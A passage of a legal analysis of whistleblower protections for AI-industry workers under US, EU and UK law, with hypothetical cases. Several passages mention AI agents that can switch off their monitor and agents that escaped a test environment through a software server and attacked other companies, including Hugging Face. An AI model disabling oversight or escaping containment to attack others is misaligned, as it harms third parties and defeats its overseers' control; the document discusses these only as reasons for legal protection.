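Two financial laws come closest to covering AI employees in general. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay but protects fewer people. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An engineer who is fired for telling her manager about a fraud before she reports it to the SEC could have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under Dodd-Frank.

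Sarbanes-Oxley protection generally depends on whether an AI employee's company is listed on a stock market. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is listed, so the Act could protect a US researcher at DeepMind who reported that investors had received false information about a model. This protection would have been less certain before 2010, when Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

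Staff at a privately held developer generally have to rely on Dodd-Frank, which protects them only if they report to the SEC. Private companies can break securities law too, for instance by misleading their investors. If the company later lists its shares, Sarbanes-Oxley also protects staff who report internally. They may also have more to report, since listed companies must regularly make statements to investors.

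Neither law helps an employee who reports a danger that the company has described accurately. Even if Nora's company were listed and had hidden her test result from investors, she would have to explain why a shareholder would care that the model can switch off its monitor.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the US Senate in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect people who report either of two things.

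The first is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the current state of the art. The employee does not have to believe the theft would cause a catastrophe, whereas California's section 1107.1 often requires that belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak defences against foreign governments fits this clause closely.

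The second is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum for deaths or computing power. A weapon that would harm 49 people could qualify, and so could a deadly cyberattack that a criminal gang directs step by step.

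The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They don't have to work for an AI company, so a nurse could report a hospital's dangerous diagnostic system. The bill defines AI very broadly but excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

A person may report to the US Attorney General, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, and may also testify or assist in an official investigation. The list does not include journalists or private safety groups.

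It may also leave out the federal office best able to understand a technical warning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as nonregulatory. A company could argue that a report to CAISI is not protected, so an employee would be safer writing to the FBI or a member of Congress.

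An employee whose company punishes her for a protected report would proceed as follows:

1. She complains to the Labor Department, which follows the procedure in the airline whistleblower law. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment.
2. If the department has not reached a final decision after 180 days, and she has not delayed it in bad faith, she can sue in a federal district court. Either side can have a jury.
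3. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

Under the bill, an employee may have only 90 days to act, because she must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. The airline law allows 90 days for that complaint, and the bill sets no other deadline. An engineer who spent four months looking for work before she called a lawyer could lose her claim. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights a six-year period for filing a claim, but that period applies only to lawsuits. The bill bars lawsuits more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take the later of the first two dates to count, although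 the text could also mean the earlier one.

No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a retaliation claim into arbitration, so a case like Nora's would stay in open court. The bill would not have helped Sarah Wynn-Williams promote her memoir about Facebook, because it does not protect disclosures to the public.

### An engineer who foresees an escape

An engineer reviewing the plans for a security test might notice that the test machines have no internet connection, but the server that supplies their software does. Knowing that the agents to be tested are good at finding security flaws, she might conclude that the agents could get out through the server and attack other companies, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

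She could not easily call this an AI security vulnerability, because that clause concerns people who acquire the technology, and she is worried about what the technology will do to others. She has no breach of federal law to report, since no break-in has happened yet. She would therefore have to rely on the clause on danger. Her warning is specific, because she can name the model, the server and the route. Whether the danger is substantial depends on what the agents could do outside. An attack on a hospital threatens public safety more obviously than an attack on a website that hosts AI models.

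The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is another obstacle for the engineer. The bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that conduct amounts to an AI violation, so she could be wrong about both the danger and the company's response and still be protected. But she needs reasonable grounds for both beliefs, and she may not know what her managers have done about the problem. Gitau and colleagues, who say the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, slightly overstate the burden when they argue that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate.

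If she warns her manager and nothing changes for a month, she has good grounds to report a failure. If the company instead rebuilds the server and restarts the test two days later, as OpenAI did after its server crashed, it can say that it responded. A court would then have to decide whether the response was "appropriate", which the bill does not define. Gitau and colleagues warn that even a cosmetic response could give the employer a defence.

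Her first warning to her manager may be the least protected, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond and so arguably has not failed to do so. If the manager fired her on the spot, the company could say that she had reported a danger, not an AI violation. She could answer that approving such a test was itself the failure, and a court might agree, but that argument is untested. She would face the same difficulty if she went straight to the FBI.

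Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, leaving a test much like the one that has protected federal employees for decades. That test seems better, especially for first warnings. Keeping the phrase could direct complaints at companies that ignore dangers and away from those already fixing them, but a company that is fixing a problem loses little if the law forbids it to fire the person who found it.

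### Other proposed changes

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to state that lost pay includes equity. An engineer on Anthropic's median pay earns about $557,000 a year. If half of that is equity and she is out of work for two years, double back pay comes to about $2.2 million with the equity included and $1.1 million without it.

For employees on visas, delay does more harm than a low award. An H-1B holder who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor but must wait 180 days to sue, so she could win her case after she had already left the country. Under the proposed amendment, a company that withdrew her visa petition because of a protected report would be retaliating. If she made a credible case with documents, the government would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. This would give some people a reason to file weak complaints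 to stay in the country, which is presumably why the proposal requires documents.

The bill does not protect outside evaluators from the developer whose model they test, because their staff work for someone else and the developer may not pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering any person or organisation with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also let evaluators go directly to court, since a complaint to the Labor Department makes little sense for an organisation that has lost access rather than a job.

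Their most controversial amendment would protect disclosures to the public in three situations:

- The person has already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that reporting through official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

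This protection would not cover classified information. The first two conditions describe a last resort. The third is much looser, because an employee who had watched colleagues lose their jobs could reasonably expect retaliation and go to a newspaper first. Congress could limit the third condition to employees who also have good reason to distrust the government agencies they could tell.

To deter violations, Gitau and colleagues suggest fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide annual revenue for each one. A developer with revenue of $5 billion could be fined $50 million, compared with California's maximum of $10,000. They would also make wilful retaliation a crime, and have courts presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. Luskin would let employees report that a company had broken its own safety rules, such as by rushing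 its tests. This would bring the bill closer to SB 53, which already lets employees report breaches of large developers' published frameworks.

AI companies do not appear to have objected publicly to S. 1792. One sponsor of California's law said they worried about trade secrets during the debate over it, and they could raise the same concern here. That concern is weaker when disclosures go only to officials and managers than it would be under the amendment on public disclosure. Employers outside the AI industry might reasonably object to the bill's breadth, since it would cover almost any business whose staff use AI. Bullock, by contrast, said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that if anything the bill does not go far enough.

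### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. More than a year after the referral, the unofficial tracker Legisletter still listed it as the latest action (*S. 1792*).

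Grassley then tried to bypass the committee in two ways. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

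In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported in November that the bill was still pending but did not name an objector. Senators can block such requests privately, so the public does not always learn who objected.

None of these protections appears to have become law by early December. S. 1792 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, Grassley or another senator would have to reintroduce it.

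### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a competing proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would put federal safety rules on frontier developers and, in exchange, override many state AI laws for three years.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a draft whistleblower clause with the same double back pay as Grassley's bill. But the clause protects only people who report a breach of federal law, so the engineer who foresaw the escape would probably have no protection until something illegal happened. The draft has no equivalent of California's protection for reports of catastrophic risk, so the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) is too generous in saying that it turns leading state protections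 into national standards. Bullock adds that California and other states already protect employees who report breaches of federal law. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the draft.

The clause would still be useful because the draft would also create new federal duties. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who saw her company ignore its framework could report a breach of federal law. This would improve protection for employees in states with weak whistleblower laws.

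*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors have since split it into 11 bills to avoid sending one bill to as many as eight committees. A separate FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the safety rules for the most powerful models. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. Saxena's summary of the FRONTIER Act covers published safety plans, incident reports and outside review, but does not mention whistleblowers.

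### How pre-emption could weaken state protection

Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws with a federal statute. The Great American AI Act would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but not laws that apply to every industry. Bullock expects it to displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, applies to every industry and would survive pre-emption. But it protects reports of violations, and if SB 53 ceased to apply, there would be no violations of it to report. A coalition of whistleblower groups, joined by Daniel Kokotajlo, warned Congress in a letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that employees would keep "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". The coalition supports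 Grassley's bill but refuses to accept it in exchange for pre-emption.

How much an employee would lose depends on what, if anything, Congress enacts in place of the state laws. The table covers an employee of a large developer in California who tells the right official. The last column is for the case where Congress overrides state AI laws and adds no new duties.

| What she reports | Law in 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Pre-emption alone |
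|---|---|---|---|
| The company ignored its published safety framework | Protected, because this violates SB 53 | Protected, because this would violate the new federal duty | Probably not protected |
| The company's public summary of its training data is false | Protected, because California requires the summary | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Protected if she is a covered employee | Uncertain | Uncertain |
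| The company defrauded its shareholders | Protected | Protected | Protected |

The coalition's warning is therefore strongest against a bill that overrides state law without replacing it. The House passed such a ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, and the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to strike the proposal. The warning is weaker against a bill that replaces each state duty with a federal one. The draft replaces state duties on safety frameworks but not California's rule on training data, which Trahan's office acknowledges the draft would override.

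The third row is uncertain because section 1107.1 is partly an employment law. The coalition assumes that pre-emption would eliminate the section's protection for reports of catastrophic risk. California could argue that a ban on firing people does not regulate how a company develops its models. A developer could answer that the section applies only to frontier developers and exists to influence how they handle risk. Bullock thinks courts would probably consider a state law's effect as well as its wording, which could help either side. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that exempts state whistleblower laws from pre-emption.

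New York and Illinois would lose less, because their general whistleblower laws apply to every industry and cover dangers as well as violations. An engineer in New York could still warn the state about a dangerous model without the RAISE Act. Whether an engineer in San Francisco could do the same would depend on how a court read section 1107.1.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill. According to Wiblin, who opposes it, the draft would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or obtain independent evaluations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, so under such a ban, employees would no longer have a violation to report if a company did neither. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the pre-emption language.

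Pre-emption would also stop states from adding duties. Bullock considers this worse than losing existing laws, because he expects states to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. Each new duty would give employees in states like California another violation they could safely report.

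## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Unlike the United States, the European Union has one whistleblower law that covers many industries. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets a minimum level of protection for people who report breaches of EU law. Each member state must implement it through a national law, which may be more generous. All of them had passed one by July 2025. But according to Koivula and Koch's guide to how the Directive relates to EU law on AI, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had found in 2024 that several of these laws fell short, including on protection against retaliation.

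The Directive applies to listed areas such as product safety, public health, consumer protection, personal data and network security. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She may report a breach that has not happened yet if it is very likely. She may also report conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

### Whom the Directive protects

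The Directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, whereas California's SB 53 protects only some of a developer's employees. The Directive covers self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, suppliers' staff, former staff, and job applicants who discover a breach during recruitment. It also protects people who help the whistleblower in confidence, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report.

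The Directive also protects organisations that a whistleblower owns or works for. If an evaluator's employee reported a developer and the developer cancelled the evaluator's contract in response, the evaluator could have a claim. None of the US laws described so far would give the evaluator a claim.

The Directive forbids many forms of retaliation, including bad references, industry blacklists, psychiatric referrals and the early termination of a contract for services. Contractors most need the protection against early termination, because a company can end their work without dismissing them as employees.

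### Reporting and going public

A whistleblower can report to her company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. The company or authority must normally acknowledge her report within seven days and tell her within three months what it has done or plans to do. An authority can take six months if it has good reason. An authority that lacks the power to deal with the problem must pass the report to one that has it, so choosing the wrong office is less dangerous than in California.

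Article 15 protects a person who goes public in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. Telling only her employer is not enough.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

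Gitau and colleagues want similar exceptions in US federal law, but their version would let an employee go public if she feared retaliation after using any official channel. The Directive's test is whether reporting to the authority would be risky or futile, so distrust of her manager alone would not justify going to a newspaper.

The exception for imminent danger is important in AI because harm can occur before the deadlines pass. An engineer at OpenAI had about two weeks to object before the attack on Hugging Face, so a three-month wait for an answer would have been too long.

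The Directive covers reports to the company or an authority and public disclosures, but not confidential messages to a private safety group. Under the Directive alone, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would therefore have had much the same difficulty over their messages to METR and Greenblatt as they have in California.

### Burden of proof and liability

Article 21 of the Directive makes retaliation much easier to prove. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered some harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under California's contributing-factor test, the employee must prove the link between the report and the harm herself, so OpenAI might win there simply because she had no evidence of its motive. A company in a European court could not win that way. California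 is stricter on employers at the next step, however, because it requires clear and convincing evidence from them, while the Directive sets no particular standard of proof.

Article 21 also protects whistleblowers from lawsuits. A person who reports under the Directive is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, revealing a trade secret, defaming the company or infringing its copyright, if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Disclosing a single test log would often meet that condition, but disclosing a model's weights hardly ever would.

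A whistleblower is also not liable for obtaining the information, unless the way she obtained it was itself a crime. She would normally be safe if she copied a log that she was allowed to open, even if copying it broke company policy, but prosecutors could still charge her if she broke into a colleague's account to get it. OpenAI's policy doesn't specify when the law lets staff take documents, but Article 21 makes this fairly clear for staff in Europe.

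No contract can waive these rights, and an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute cannot limit them. The Directive does not override protections for classified information or communications between lawyers and clients. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

### The link to the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Before then, people who reported such infringements had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned an area the Directive already covered, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

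Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. It did not change Article 87, but it delayed many of the duties whose breach a whistleblower might report. Requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces, now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, an engineer who finds that such a system would fail the requirements is protected in principle but usually has no breach to report.

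The delay does not affect the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Someone who warns that a company has failed to address one of these risks is therefore often also reporting a breach of the Act.

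This narrows the problem of dangers that are legal. Suppose Nora's company publishes her test result in full and releases the model in Europe anyway. In California, she would have to show that the danger met the definition of a catastrophic risk. Under the AI Act, a colleague in Europe could report that the company had not done enough to reduce the risk, without having to estimate how many people might die.

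### The AI Office's reporting tool

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a company the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The office also has a complaint tool that anyone can use, but complainants must identify themselves.

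Pingen reports that the whistleblower tool uses certified encryption. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then follows the Directive's deadline of three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) states that three designated staff receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share her identity with third parties. AIWI, which gave some advice on the tool's design, says it cannot verify these protections in practice.

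When a report describes no violation of the law, the EU's AI Office can do more with it than California's Attorney General can. The office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself and request access to source code, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These powers date only from August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the office will use them.

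### What the EU rules leave out

The AI Act's biggest gap is that it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is released (the Act's text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws). This exclusion could cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The exclusion may not be complete. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, so at least one duty can start before release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though an accidental escape onto the internet probably does not count as such a test. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether someone who reports a risk that arises only from internal use would be protected. That person might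 have a better case under another area of EU law, such as data protection law if the test had exposed personal data.

The Directive does not cover most staff of US developers because they work in the United States. Nora could send her log to the AI Office from San Francisco, but the Directive would not stop her company from firing her. California's section 1107.1 would not help either, because foreign regulators are not among the recipients it lists. AIWI suggests that some Americans could be protected through the SEC's whistleblower programme if their company had misled shareholders, but they would have to follow a separate procedure.

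### The United Kingdom

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to Britain's main employment statute. Workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the following:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to any individual's health or safety
- damage to the environment
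- sexual harassment, since April 2026
- deliberate concealment of any of these

Workers in the UK can report a danger to health or safety even if it breaks no law, and no matter how few people it threatens. A London engineer could therefore report a model that would probably help someone poison 49 people. She could also report that her company had violated SB 53 or the AI Act, because the legal obligation it breached can arise under foreign law.

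The Act is less suited to warnings about unlikely disasters. The wrongdoing or danger must have occurred, be occurring or be "likely to occur", according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). An engineer who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% would struggle to call it likely. She could argue that exposing people to that risk already endangers them, as a faulty brake endangers a driver before any crash, but a tribunal might disagree.

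UK employees dismissed for making a disclosure can claim unfair dismissal from their first day at work, and compensation has no statutory cap, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). But the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal. A company that fired an engineer mostly for copying files and partly for her report could therefore win in a UK tribunal, even if it would lose the same case in California.

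British law also has no equivalent of Article 21's rule on obtaining information. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in, even though the law protected what he told it about the weakness. An AI company could likewise discipline a worker who attacked its systems without permission to show that they were insecure.

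### Prescribed persons

Workers in Britain can report to their employer or to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official government list. The list has more than 60 organisations and individuals, according to the government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*. A report to a prescribed person must concern a matter within that person's remit, and the worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. A report to her employer does not have to meet this higher standard.

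Britain has no general AI regulator to put on the government's whistleblowing list. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear to have been on the list before June 2026. An order that took effect on 2 June added new bodies, but the update note on the list, *Whistleblowing* (2023), does not name them, so a worker should check the current list before sending the institute anything. She could also go to a regulator for a related field, such as the Information Commissioner for misuse of personal data, or to her Member of Parliament.

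If none of these is suitable, she may be able to tell someone else, such as the AI Security Institute, a journalist or a private safety group. The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, lists the situations that can justify such a disclosure:

- No prescribed person exists for the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer would destroy or hide the evidence.
- She has already given her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same information.
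- The failure is "exceptionally serious", a term that the law leaves to tribunals and courts.

A London researcher must also meet other conditions, including that her disclosure was reasonable. But UK law still gives her an argument for protection if she confidentially warns an organisation like METR. Neither California law nor the Directive's minimum offers that argument.

### Reforms under discussion

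On 12 October 2026 the British government opened its most comprehensive review of whistleblowing law since 1998. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and the government has not yet changed the law. It is asking whether the list of wrongdoing that whistleblowers are protected for reporting should include AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. Current law already covers many dangers to life, so the addition would matter most for other risks, such as a model leaking defence secrets without breaking any law or injuring anyone.

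The government is also considering dropping the "substantially true" condition for reports to regulators. This would help AI workers who have seen one alarming log and cannot tell how often the behaviour occurs. Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) warns that the change could also encourage speculative allegations and burden regulators.

Under a UK government consultation, private employers with 50 or more staff might have to set up whistleblowing procedures and follow up on reports, as the EU Directive already requires. The consultation also proposes giving dismissed employees 14 days instead of seven to ask a tribunal for temporary reinstatement, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*. The government doubts that Britain needs an independent whistleblowing body. A member of the House of Lords proposed one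 in 2025 that could set minimum standards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025).

### A contractor in Dublin or London

Maeve, a hypothetical self-employed contractor, tests models for a US developer from her home in Dublin. She finds that a model on sale in Europe can switch off its monitor, and that the company left this out of its risk assessment. She copies the test log, which she is allowed to open, and sends it to the AI Office. The company works out who sent it and ends her contract.

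She has a strong case because the Directive covers contractors, her report concerns a duty under the AI Act, and the company would have to justify ending the contract. If the model were unreleased, she might have no breach of the AI Act to report. Ireland's own whistleblower law would then help her, because it also covers danger to anyone's health or safety.

If Maeve lived in London, her first problem would be her employment status. The Act protects employees, agency workers and others classed as "workers", but not the genuinely self-employed. A tribunal would consider how much control the company had over her and whether she had to do the work personally. If she set her own hours and could send a substitute, she would probably have no claim, however serious the danger. The government initially thinks some self-employed people have a good case for inclusion, according to Littler Mendelson's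 *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

| Maeve's situation | The Directive's minimum | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| She is self-employed | Protected | Not protected unless a tribunal classes her as a worker |
| She reports a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office | Protected | Protected only if she meets the conditions for telling someone other than a prescribed person |
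| She tells her client about a danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Protected if she is a worker and someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk |
| She warns a private safety group in confidence | Probably not protected | Protected only if she is a worker and meets the same conditions as for the AI Office |
| She copies a log that she may open | Not liable if she needed it to reveal a breach | No specific protection for the copying |

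Her contract may say that California law governs it. Koivula and Koch write that people based in the EU are covered even if they have a non-EU contract, but AIWI describes the protection as applying to contracts under EU law. The Directive's text does not settle the question. The company might also sue her in California for breach of confidence. A judge there would not be bound to apply Article 21, and the US trade-secret shield covers disclosures to American officials, not to the AI Office.

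## Immunity for handing over company secrets

A company that cannot lawfully fire a whistleblower may still be able to sue her over the evidence she took. If Nora copies a test log for the California Attorney General, her employer could claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement, misappropriated a trade secret or kept company property, which lawyers call conversion. Prosecutors could also charge her with theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government.

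The trade-secret immunity that Congress created in 2016, section 1833(b) of that code, removes some of these threats but leaves others in place.

### What the immunity requires

The immunity blocks civil and criminal liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law". To qualify, a person must disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so it can protect a self-employed tester whom SB 53 does not cover.

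Because the disclosure must be confidential, the immunity probably doesn't cover attaching the log to a public comment on a proposed regulation, even though officials would read it there.

Any federal, state or local official can receive the secret. Nora could therefore send her log to California's Office of Emergency Services or the federal CAISI without trade-secret liability, although a report to either might not protect her job. Journalists and researchers at private safety groups such as METR do not qualify. A lawyer at such a group might qualify, because the statute does not require the attorney to represent her. But that reading is untested and would be hard to defend if the lawyer then showed the log to the group's researchers. Her own lawyer is a safer choice, since the immunity also covers secrets that reach an official "indirectly".

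Nora needs only to suspect a violation, and she can be wrong. But if her company published her result in full and released the model anyway, she may have no violation to suspect. The company could then sue her over the log, even if SB 53 stopped it from firing her. She could still ask a lawyer whether the release broke the company's own safety framework, because the immunity also covers investigating a suspected violation. An engineer who is sure that the company broke no law could not rely on this, because she has no suspicion to investigate.

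Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to reports of a substantial and specific danger. This would do companies little harm, because whistleblowers could still share secrets only with officials and lawyers, in confidence.

The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot see. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secrets to her lawyer and use them in the case, as long as any document containing them is filed under seal.

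### The notice employers must give

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract governing confidential information that they have signed or updated since May 2016. Under the U.S. Code, a cross-reference to the company's policy on reporting suspected violations is enough.

An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but it cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees under the federal Act from a person it failed to notify. Exemplary damages punish wilful and malicious conduct and can reach twice the ordinary damages. If a court put a developer's loss at $2 million, an engineer who had received no notice would owe $2 million, while one who had received it could owe up to $6 million plus fees. Either sum would ruin most people, so the penalty for omitting the notice does little to reassure a frightened employee, and the company loses nothing by it unless it sues and wins.

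### How courts have applied the immunity

Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, tried to use the immunity within months of its creation. In September 2016, four days after company lawyers interviewed him about claims handling, cameras filmed him leaving the office on a Sunday with two boxes and a briefcase. He later took a shopping bag full of documents and his laptop. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his lawyer and refused to hand them back, and Unum sued.

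In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because he could not tell from Unum's complaint what the documents contained, whether Loftus had given them all to his lawyer, or what violation Loftus suspected. The judge ordered Loftus and the lawyer to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy their copies and give nothing to anyone else without permission. He based that order on Unum's claim of conversion, which the immunity does not mention.

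Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, criticized the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argues that immunity should end a lawsuit before the whistleblower has to pay to fight it, and that the order presumably stopped Loftus from giving the documents even to the government. Under Menell's approach, once an employee swears that he shared documents only with a lawyer or an official, the company would need concrete evidence to the contrary. The statute's wording partly supports the judge, because it protects people from being "held" liable but does not forbid suing them. Menell's rule would serve the law's purpose better, though, because a company can easily allege a bad motive.

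The immunity apparently first succeeded in March 2018, when a Pennsylvania judge dismissed a drug company's claim against Wendy Christian, a former employee. She had given her lawyers more than 22,000 pages of documents, according to *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018). She had done so under a court's discovery order in a discrimination case she had already filed, so her victory offers little guidance to an engineer who has to act before any lawsuit exists.

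Michael Pircio's case is closer to what an AI contractor might face. He worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with financial law. In 2020, after a corruption indictment in Ohio implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, he downloaded 57 of the company's files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. The companies alleged that he did this after Clearsulting fired him.

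In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), in the Northern District of Ohio, the companies argued that Pircio might have had motives other than whistleblowing, and that the immunity covered disclosing secrets but not acquiring them. The judge rejected both arguments. He found that speculation about motives was not enough when nobody alleged that Pircio had shared the files more widely, and that it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower who hands over a secret but punish him for obtaining it. The judge dismissed the trade-secret claims but left the companies free to pursue some other claims in state court.

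Pircio won early largely because his lawyer had stated in writing who received the documents. When Clearsulting told Pircio to delete any confidential information he had taken, the lawyer replied the next day that Pircio had shared documents only with him and, through him, with the government. The companies attached that letter to their complaint, so the judge could rely on it. The judge in Loftus's case had no comparable account of where everything had gone.

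The immunity does not cover other uses of the same secret. In a Utah case that the Ohio judge discussed, the defendants had allegedly given documents to the Justice Department but also used trade secrets to solicit patients. The Utah court protected only the disclosures. Similarly, an engineer who used a log to report a hazard and then to help a rival developer would be immune only for the report.

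### When the company sues over the contract

Section 1833(b) covers only trade-secret law, so a company can try to avoid it by suing for breach of contract. Article 21 of the EU Directive blocks both trade-secret and contract claims. American whistleblowers have to argue instead that enforcing the contract would be against public policy, as Charles Matthew Erhart did in his case against BofI, a bank in San Diego.

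Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, believed, among other things, that the bank had withheld information from the SEC. In early 2015 he contacted the SEC and the bank's main regulator. He also emailed files to himself, copied others to a USB drive and sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, because he feared the bank would destroy the evidence. The bank fired him in June. He sued in October, and after the New York Times reported the lawsuit, the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30%. BofI countersued within days.

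In the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), the judge considered each use of the files separately:

- The bank could not enforce its confidentiality agreement against what he had told regulators.
- He could keep copies if taking them was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations, which was a question for the jury.
- Emailing his mother could be protected if he was guarding relevant evidence against a reasonable fear of destruction.
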